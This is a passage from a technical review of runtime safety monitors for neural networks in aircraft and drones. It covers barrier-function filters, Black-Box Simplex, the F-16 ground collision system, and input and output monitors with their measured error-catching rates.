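For the drone, let u be its acceleration towards the line. The condition then becomes u ≤ a(kh/v − 1). With the drone still at 10 metres per second, a = 4 and k = 1, the filter sets these limits:

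| Distance from the line | h | Limit on the network's command |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | 20 | May accelerate at up to 4 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 10 | May hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 17.5 m | 5 | Must brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 12.5 m | 0 | Must brake at 4 m/s² |

If the network is already braking at 3 m/s² when the drone is 17.5 metres away, the filter changes nothing. A switch that accounted for every permitted command would already have taken control and applied full braking. A smaller k makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

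A filter needs more complicated code than a switch because it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and developers have to assure the software that does this. A filter with an explicit barrier function can in theory work without a separate backup, but Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup in case the filter finds no acceptable command. In their simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches. They write that the second edition of F3269 makes it possible to use filters. Since the switch it describes passes exactly one output, a designer would presumably have to present the filter as the recovery function.

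### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying the backup is hard when it has to do something complicated, such as steering several aircraft around one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plan during flight instead, so the backup can be another neural network.

At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
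2. The backup proposes a plan that starts with this command and then takes the aircraft to safety.
3. A verified decision module simulates the plan. If the aircraft would stay safe during the plan and for ever afterwards, the module stores it in place of the old one. If the plan is unsafe or arrives late, the module keeps the old one.
4. The aircraft carries out the next command in the stored plan.

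Each new plan begins with the main controller's command, so that controller is effectively flying the aircraft as long as new plans keep passing. When a plan fails, the aircraft continues with the last one that passed. The proof is again by induction, since the module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller is never overridden if three conditions hold: its commands are always recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

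This requires assuring the decision module and its model of the aircraft instead of the backup. It also fits F3269 awkwardly, because the standard requires an assured recovery function. A designer could argue that the stored plan is the recovery function and that the planner is a second complex function.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side at 807 feet per second, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks give turning advice about one intruder at a time, so each aircraft ran them against every other aircraft and followed the advice about the closest. The decision module required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart, while a near mid-air collision means passing within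 500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the avoidance networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the design changed a near collision into a safe pass. With four, the networks were safe by themselves but steered the aircraft much farther off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

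These results support the logic of the design more than its readiness for flight. The F-16 simulations had no wind or sensor error, and the decision module could predict the aircraft's motion with the same model that produced it, so the assumption of a correct model held automatically. In real flight, ordinary position error would be larger than the half-foot margin in the 15-aircraft case. Mehmood and colleagues did include uncertainty in a separate test, in which a laptop calculated the possible future positions of seven simulated robots in about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations of motion were much simpler than the F-16's.

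Computing time could also be a problem. The laptop simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. If a check is late, the aircraft safely keeps following its stored plan, but the main controller would seldom be in charge. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would help.

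### The F-16's ground collision system

The best evidence from service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the student pilot over Arizona. It uses online simulation to predict the path that the F-16 would follow if it rolled wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system flies that manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

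The system waits until the last moment to take over, but the aircraft can still be quite high at that point if it is diving fast. Popular Science describes two cases over Nevada in which the pilot passed out and the system took over, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

The system waits this long by design. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. The third priority depends on the second, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a climb when no collision was coming, would probably make pilots do that.

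The designers therefore had to define a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured the "time available", which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available than this is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. For low flying, pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

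*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a filter for the same task that adjusts to the flight conditions to avoid intervening too soon. A designer could accept more early interventions with a neural network than with F-16 pilots, who might turn off a monitor that annoyed them, but each intervention would still interrupt the flight.

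Lockheed Martin, the system's developer, credits it on its *Auto GCAS* page with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. These are still the latest figures. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave them as minimums when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also about to put it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

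Counting saves is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* explains that for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The list of saves can't confirm that figure, because it doesn't include collisions that the system failed to prevent. Still, the saves are strong evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft without information about why the pilot is flying it into the ground.

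### How much performance does the envelope cost?

A monitor that assumes the worst command and the worst wind will sometimes take control from the network when its next command would have been safe. At 10 metres per second, the drone can stop in 12.5 metres, but allowing for any command over the next half second raises the limit to 23.5 metres. If the wind can also push the drone towards the line at 1 m/s², and its position may be wrong by 2 metres, the limit is about 34 metres, nearly three times the stopping distance.

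Sets calculated in advance can make this worse. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that, for complicated vehicles, these sets may be much smaller than the largest safe set. They suggest comparing designs by how long the backup is in control, how much it changes the commands and how much freedom it leaves the main controller.

The loss can be small, at least in simulation. The four F-16s flew closer to their intended routes with Black-Box Simplex than with the avoidance networks alone. In another test by Mehmood and colleagues, 12 robots crossed a circle at once. The decision module rejected the main controller's command ten times, but every robot reached its target. The closest pair came within 1.724 units of each other, and the minimum allowed was 1.7, so the robots used nearly all the space available. Neither test measured the loss for a learned controller on a real aircraft.

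Designers can recover some of the lost space without weakening the proof. For the drone in still air with exact position data, checking ten times a second instead of twice reduces the limit from 23.5 metres to about 14.5. Reading the network's command and using a backup that can brake harder also help.

Landing is more difficult, because the aircraft has to fly towards the ground. Auto GCAS avoids the problem by not activating during landings. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when a system it depends on has failed, so it doesn't protect the pilot at those times. A monitor for a network that lands the aircraft can't turn itself off on the approach, so its designers would need bounds that allow a normal descent to the runway but leave enough height to climb away from a bad one.

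## How do input monitors recognise unfamiliar data, and how often are they right?

Some input monitors compare flight conditions such as height and speed with limits set by engineers. Others compare the camera image with the network's training images. F3269 requires neither, but EASA, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, expects applicants to monitor both the range and the distribution of a learned component's inputs.

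These monitors detect large changes in an image well but are much worse at predicting when the network will fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a rule check, an image monitor and a model monitor together on pictures of runways. The three rejected about half of the images on which the network failed and 39% of those on which it succeeded.

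### Rules about operating conditions

The simplest input monitor is a rule check that compares the flight with a list of limits. The limits describe the conditions in which the learned component is designed to work, which EASA calls the operational design domain.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tried this at the German Aerospace Center with a six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi. A network searched the images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing pad. The team set these limits:

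- **Height:** 20 to 50 metres above the ground, because people cover fewer pixels from higher up.
- **Speed:** no more than 10 metres per second, because faster flight can blur the image.
- **Camera angle:** within 10 degrees of vertical, because a tilt changes what a person looks like from above.
- **Place:** inside a geofence on the airfield, where the background is plain and there are no trees, cars or houses.

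Even a rule this simple takes some work to check. The satellite receiver gave the drone's height relative to a model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain height, taken from a map, to get the height above the ground.

The team made twelve flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Over all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. These figures were 87% and 96% within the limits.

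The improvement is large partly because the team deliberately flew well outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. It would be smaller on ordinary flights. Even within the limits, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. A rule check can't catch those misses, because the height, speed and angle were all acceptable.

### Statistics of the image

A monitor also cannot detect a dirty lens or a failing camera sensor from flight conditions. To catch these faults, Torens and colleagues calculated four properties of each image, chosen after interviews with experts on machine perception.

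| Property | How the monitor calculates it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey level, scaled from 0 to 1 | Too much or too little exposure |
| Saturation | Average strength of colour, scaled from 0 to 1 | Haze |
| Entropy | How evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours | Blur |

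The entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. Dividing by 8, the largest possible value, gives a number from 0 to 1. An image in a single shade of grey scores 0, and one that uses every shade equally scores 1.

To build the monitor, developers calculate each property for every training image and fit a curve to the values. Torens and colleagues used a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The developers then choose which values count as unfamiliar, such as the most extreme 1% of the fitted distribution. If nearly all the training images have a brightness between 0.35 and 0.70, for instance, the monitor rejects an image with a brightness of 0.80.

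The choice of quantile sets a minimum rate of false alarms. If each of the four tests rejects 1% of ordinary images, and an image has to pass all four, the monitor can reject up to 4% of ordinary images.

Separate tests can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values. Suppose brightness and saturation usually rise and fall together in the training images, with a correlation of 0.9. One new image is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both. Another is 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in saturation. Both images pass the separate tests, although the second is very unusual. Torens and colleagues therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account. For two properties x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r, it is

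d = √[(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)]

This gives about 1.5 for the first image and 6.7 for the second, so a cut-off of 3 would reject only the second.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a camera fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape, compared with at least 0.1 in the comparison images. A cut-off between these values would have caught every blurred image, while a monitor using only the other three properties would probably have missed them. Developers therefore have to guess which properties a fault will change.

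### Reconstruction error and learned distances

A learned monitor avoids some of that guesswork. The most common kind uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking system, describes the procedure:

1. Developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the main network, until it can rebuild them well.
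2. In operation, the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each new image.
3. The monitor calculates the average squared difference between the pixels of the two versions, which is the reconstruction error.
4. If the error is above a threshold, the monitor rejects the image.

An autoencoder trained only on summer images has not learned to compress images of snow, so it will probably reconstruct a snowy runway with high error.

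In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway while a network estimated its position from camera images. Both the network and the autoencoder had learned from clear morning images. When the autoencoder's reconstruction error was too high, the aircraft braked to a stop. More than 80% of the interrupted runs would otherwise have failed.

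Subtle changes are harder to detect. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) applies the same technique to a different problem, finding propeller damage from a drone's vibrations. When the propellers were visibly chipped, bent or cut, an autoencoder separated damaged from healthy ones almost perfectly. On another drone with slighter damage, it falsely flagged 42% of the healthy samples when set to detect 80% of the damaged ones. A version designed for sequences of measurements falsely flagged 71%.

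Developers can also measure unfamiliarity directly from the compressed list of numbers. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) uses a type of autoencoder that places the training images around zero in the compressed space, so a new image far from zero counts as unfamiliar. This monitor ran in real time on a prototype taxiing system and flagged some unusual images. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, describes a similar method in which a network maps the training data into a sphere and a new image's distance from the centre measures how unfamiliar it is.

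These methods can detect changes that nobody thought to measure, but a high score doesn't tell anyone what is wrong with the image.

### Monitors inside the network

A model monitor checks activity inside the network while the network processes the image. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a simple version called box abstraction, which relies on the observation that the last few layers of a network respond similarly to inputs of the same class.

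Developers run the training data through the network and record the value of each neuron in one of these layers, leaving out inputs that the network classified wrongly. For each class, they then note the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and these ranges form a box.

In an example by Henzinger and colleagues, the layer has two neurons. For one class, the first neuron's value stayed between 0 and 0.04 during training, and the second's between 0.27 and 0.39. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts the answer if the neurons' values are, for example, 0.02 and 0.35. It rejects the answer if the first value is 0.20 instead, because that neuron was never that high for this class in training.

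The check is fast, because it needs only two comparisons per neuron, and it never rejects an input used to build the box. Its main weakness is that a box can contain a lot of empty space, and a misclassified input will pass if its neuron values fall there. Using several small boxes for each class reduces this problem. Leaving misclassified training inputs out when building the boxes also helps a little. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

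Many researchers also describe model monitors, which check the values of a network's neurons, as out-of-distribution detection, but Dario and colleagues put them in a separate class. These values depend on both the image and the network, so unusual values may mean that the image is strange or that the network has misread an ordinary image, and the monitor can't distinguish these cases. Developers also have to rebuild a model monitor whenever they retrain the network, while a brightness check needs changing only if the training images change. But a model monitor may catch a mistake on a familiar-looking image, which an input monitor is designed to accept.

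An even simpler monitor checks the network's own confidence score. But Henzinger and colleagues point out that networks are not trained to give lower scores on unfamiliar inputs, so a network can give a wrong answer with a high score.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) developed a model monitor that people can inspect more easily. Their network finds the four corners of a runway. They broke its internal activity into 512 recurring patterns and checked how often each occurred in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. Patterns that were about equally common in all four sources tended to respond to the runway itself, such as its edges and threshold markings. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources tended to respond to the style of the images. About 82% of the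 weight in the network's final step fell on the patterns that were about equally common in all sources.

The monitor checks for 34 of the 512 patterns and rejects the image if it finds too few of them. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranks the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. The images without a runway were cropped from the same pictures to leave out all four corners of the runway.

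This result shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not whether it can detect when the network has misplaced a corner. Detecting misplaced corners matters because half of the test images had an average corner error of more than 1.9 pixels, and Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

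Novelty detection is based on the assumption that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on everything else. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is only a rough guide, and that safety depends on the network's scope, which they define as all the inputs it answers correctly. A novelty detector will reject correct answers to unfamiliar inputs and accept wrong answers to familiar ones.

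They illustrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness of the images, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar. A detector that rejected every image with doubled brightness would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

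Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of the network's errors and reject some of its correct answers. Given 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened by a factor of three, it would reject all the brightened images and none of the originals. The network is wrong on 448 of the brightened images and 63 of the originals, so the detector would catch 448 of the 511 errors (88%) but also reject 552 correct answers.

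Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 tests, using two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained only classes the networks had not been trained on, so every answer had to be wrong. Even in most of these tests, which should be the easiest, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on images with changed brightness, added blur or coarser pixels, and on images deliberately altered to fool the network.

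Developers should test a monitor on whether it catches errors, which they can measure on any labelled data. Guérin and colleagues found that the monitors best at detecting novelty were not always best at detecting errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors don't measure novelty properly. Some treat the network's uncertainty as a sign of novelty, but a network can also be uncertain about a familiar image that is hard to classify. Others use distance in the network's feature space, which can also be large for familiar data. Larger models and more training data did not fix the problem. A monitor of this type can therefore fail because its score doesn't reflect novelty, or because novelty doesn't predict the network's errors.

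### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues measured how much this matters for a landing aircraft. Their network, YOLOv5-n, is a small object detector that draws a box around the runway in each image. They trained it on synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, keeping only the 7,868 of 12,212 available images that came from positions within the approach path for which they were designing the system. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training.

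An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a box where there was no runway, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. The area shared by the two boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together. A box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width, so some errors would be fairly small. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images.

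Three monitors worked in series, each checking only the images that the previous one had accepted:

1. **The rule check** compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. The data set had no weather information, so the monitor could not check the weather.
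2. **The image monitor** used the four statistics from the German Aerospace Center's work, with a cut-off for each.
3. **The model monitor** used box abstraction on the network's last layer before the output.

To score the monitors, they used three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form used here, each is a share of all the test images:

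- **Safety gain** is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the network was right and the monitor rejected the image.

The last column of the table gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted, which are the only ones the aircraft would use. It is calculated from the other figures.

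| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Rule check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image monitor | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Rule check + image monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Rule check + model monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
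| Image monitor + model monitor | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. They also rejected 39% of the network's correct answers, or 31.1% of all images.

Much of the safety gain came from the three monitors rejecting 40.8% of the images. With them, the system accepted wrong answers on 10.5% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have given about 12%, which is not much worse. Of the answers that passed all three monitors, 17.7% were still wrong.

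The image monitor contributed least. About 21% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 20% of all images, so on this test set it was hardly better than chance. Adding it to the other two monitors caused more correct answers to be rejected without making the accepted ones more reliable. The model monitor was clearly better, since 38% of the images it rejected were errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain (9.7%) is close to the sum of their separate gains (12.7%). However, three monitors that caught the same shares of the errors at random would have a combined gain of about 10.2%. The result therefore shows that the monitors didn't all catch the same errors, but not that they complement one another better than random monitors would.

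A real system would probably do better. The rule check lowers availability partly because the test set includes images from outside the approach path, where the aircraft wouldn't use the network anyway. Dario and colleagues also deliberately chose a basic image monitor to illustrate the idea. And an aircraft takes many pictures during an approach, so it can try another after a rejection, although this takes time. Dario and colleagues still consider the availability too low for safety-critical systems.

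### Fog, blur and noise

Clean images are a hard test for an image monitor, which is meant to catch images that have changed. Dario and colleagues therefore made 15 altered copies of the test set, using five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The rule check played no part in this experiment because the corruptions did not change the recorded position or attitude. These are six of the 15 results, again as shares of all the images in each set:

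| Corruption | Network wrong | Errors accepted by image monitor | Correct answers rejected by image monitor | Errors accepted by model monitor | Correct answers rejected by model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Mild defocus blur | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 8.2% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
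| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Under mild noise, the image monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on more than two-thirds of them. The monitor detected the noise, which was in every image, but could not identify which images the network could still handle. Under severe noise, rejecting everything was sensible because the network was wrong on four out of five images.

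By contrast, medium frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's error rate but barely changed the share of images the image monitor rejected, which was 19.1% for clean images and 19.4% for blurred ones. The monitor caught fewer than one in six of the errors on blurred images. The blur evidently did little to push the four statistics outside their normal ranges. In the German tests, tape over a lens had clearly changed the edge measure, so a statistic that detects one kind of blur may not detect another.

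The model monitor, which had been the best on clean images, did badly here. Under severe noise, it caught only 4.7 percentage points of the 81.6% error rate. Dario and colleagues explain that a corruption that disrupts the network can also disrupt a monitor that depends on the network's internal values. Another possible reason is that this monitor checks the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway and draws no box.

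They recommend using the image monitor first to remove obviously corrupted images, then the model monitor to judge the rest. This makes sense for noise and heavy fog, but it would not have helped much with medium frosted blur. There, 38.6% of the images had an error, and the two monitors together still accepted most of them (27.5% of all images).

### Is it acceptable to reject too much?

Dario and colleagues defend the image monitor's caution by arguing that such corruption is fairly rare. If one image in 500 has mild noise, rejecting all the noisy ones unnecessarily loses only about 0.14% of all images. A high rejection rate in rare conditions may be reasonable if it catches every error there.

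Rejecting an unfamiliar image can also be reasonable even when the network would probably get it right. Dario and colleagues know that their network copes with mild noise because they tested it with labelled images. But developers won't have tested every fault that can occur in service, so they won't know how often the network is right when a new one appears.

But rarity doesn't make up for the false alarms on clean images. The image monitor unnecessarily rejected 15% of all images this way, about 100 times the share lost in the noise example. Rarity also doesn't help with errors the monitor misses, as with frosted blur.

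Fog is a less convincing example of a rare fault, because it can last for hours and affect every aircraft approaching an airport. But the designers had already limited this network to clear daylight, so a weather rule would also have rejected foggy images if the data had made such a rule possible.

Rejecting an image can also be dangerous. The simplified measures count every rejected image as safe, but the original measures by Guerin and colleagues compare outcomes for the whole system, so a needless rejection can count as a loss of safety. For instance, a false alarm that makes an aircraft break off its approach when it is low on fuel reduces safety as well as availability.

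### Learning from failures instead of novelty

Developers can also train a monitor directly on failures, if they can produce enough of them. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes such a monitor for a simulated taxiing aircraft. The researchers calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway if it followed the vision network's estimates. They did this for morning and night, clear and overcast skies, and three runways. They labelled the camera images from those positions as failures and the others as safe, then trained a second network to tell the two apart.

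The resulting monitor rejected one kind of difficult-looking image in daylight but accepted a similar one at night, when the runway lights helped the main network to estimate the aircraft's position. A novelty detector could make this distinction only by luck, because it has no information about whether an unfamiliar feature helps or harms the network.

Developers can also use examples of failure to limit how many failures a monitor misses. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a warning system that predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares it with states from 50 unsafe simulated flights. Pilots choose the highest miss rate they will accept, and in tests on 500 further flights the actual rate stayed below that limit. This system monitors the aircraft's motion rather than a network's input, but the same calibration method could in principle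 set the threshold for an image monitor. The limit would be guaranteed only for failures like those in the calibration data, so it would not cover faults that nobody had thought to simulate, the kind developers most want a novelty detector to catch.

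## What can an output monitor check when the network is the aircraft's eyes?

An output monitor can't catch a plausible but wrong position without something to compare it with, as the earlier taxiing example showed. Having the recoverable set doesn't help if the monitor also gets the aircraft's position from the network.

An output monitor can compare the network's estimates with readings from other sensors or with the known shape of the runway. Engineers can also work out in advance which wrong estimates would steer the aircraft off the pavement and which are harmless.

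### A steady three-metre error

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate two errors while an aircraft taxis. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its nose and the centreline. Conventional software then steers the aircraft to bring both to zero. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

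Suppose the pavement extends 8 metres to each side of the line, and the network always places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the left. When the aircraft is on the line, the network estimates that it is 3 metres to the left, so the software steers right. The estimate reaches zero when the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the line, and the software holds the aircraft there.

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Yuning He and Johann Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, developed a monitor with 28 requirements for a network that does the same job. Several of them check the network's estimate. The steady error would get past nearly all of these:

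| Check | Result with the steady error |
|---|---|
| Is the estimate within a reasonable range? | Passes, because the estimate is close to zero |
| Does the estimate jump around? | Passes, because a constant error doesn't affect the rate of change |
| Is the estimate stuck at one value? | Passes, because the estimate still changes as the aircraft moves |
| Is the aircraft near the edge and pointing towards it for too long? | Passes, because the aircraft appears to be on the line |
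| Does the first estimate agree with the navigation system? | Fails if the error is there from the start and the tolerance is under three metres, but passes if the error begins later |

Monitoring the aircraft's position instead doesn't help if that position also comes from the network. A monitor set to intervene at 6 metres to the right would do so when the aircraft was really at 9 metres, already off the pavement. Designers could move the limit inwards by three metres, but only if they could prove that the error never exceeds that.

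Other requirements in the NASA monitor cover conditions where the network is likely to be wrong. In a flight simulator, a network trained only on images from 9 a.m. did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The monitor therefore allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. It can also switch between two networks. One is better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the lens, so the monitor switches to the other one when it detects dirt there.

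These rules help only against causes of wrong estimates that the designers have already found. The choice of network also depends partly on the estimate itself, since each network is more accurate on one side of the line. The paper by He and Schumann reports how the networks perform in these conditions, but not how many failures the monitor prevents.

### Estimating the position another way

In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues observe that meaningful safety checks often compare a function's output with readings from other assured sensors. Collins Aerospace took this approach in its 2020 demonstration, built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. It worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA.

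A neural network guided the steering, while three conventional monitors made their own estimates of the cross-track error:

| Monitor | How it estimates the cross-track error | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Classical computer vision | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
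| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. If the sideways velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the position will be wrong by three metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes the same three-metre error after about 25 seconds. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS position from time to time, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

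A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then uses the chosen estimate, along with data on how the aircraft brakes, to command one of three modes:

- **NORMAL:** the aircraft continues under the network's guidance.
- **SLOW:** the aircraft continues at a lower speed.
- **HALT:** the aircraft stops.

Cofer explains that slowing down shortens the stopping distance. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to become more certain, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both follow those specifications. The proof covers the decision logic but can't show that the sensors are right.

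With the steady three-metre error, the GPS monitor would show that the aircraft was three metres to the right and still five metres from the edge. The contingency manager might well leave the network in control, because the manager's job is to keep the aircraft on the pavement and it can tolerate an error that breaks Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

The team tested the morning-trained network in the afternoon and also tested, at noon, a network trained only on afternoon images. In both tests, the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no figures for how often it intervened or how close the aircraft came to the edge, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

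The wrong time of day is also an easier test for this design, because it affects the network but not GPS or the inertial sensors. Glare or a dirty lens would be a harder test if the classical vision program used the same camera as the network. If that program followed the wrong painted line, it could also pass the error to the GPS monitor at the next reset.

The demonstration included an input-side check, a confidence monitor that tested whether the network's input was representative of its training data. The system used this monitor only to let the aircraft recover after a temporary SLOW or HALT, which limits the harm its errors can do. If it wrongly rejects an image, the aircraft stays slow or stationary longer than necessary. If it wrongly accepts one, the network resumes too soon, but the position monitors are still running and can intervene again.

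### Checking the runway corners against one another

A network's output can sometimes contain enough information to detect errors in it. GPS receivers already use this idea, and aviation's version is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and correct its clock. If a fifth satellite's measurement doesn't fit the other four, at least one of the five measurements is wrong, and the receiver can detect this without any other source of position.

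Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted RAIM for a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so the network provides eight numbers. The aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, has only six unknowns. The two extra numbers make a check possible:

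1. The network predicts where each corner is in the image and how uncertain it is about each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the pose that best fits the predictions, using the runway's known dimensions.
3. The monitor calculates where the corners would appear in the image from that pose.
4. It measures the differences between these positions and the predicted ones, which are the residuals.
5. If the residuals are too large for the stated uncertainty, the monitor rejects the whole set of predictions.

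In simplified form, the test statistic is

q = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

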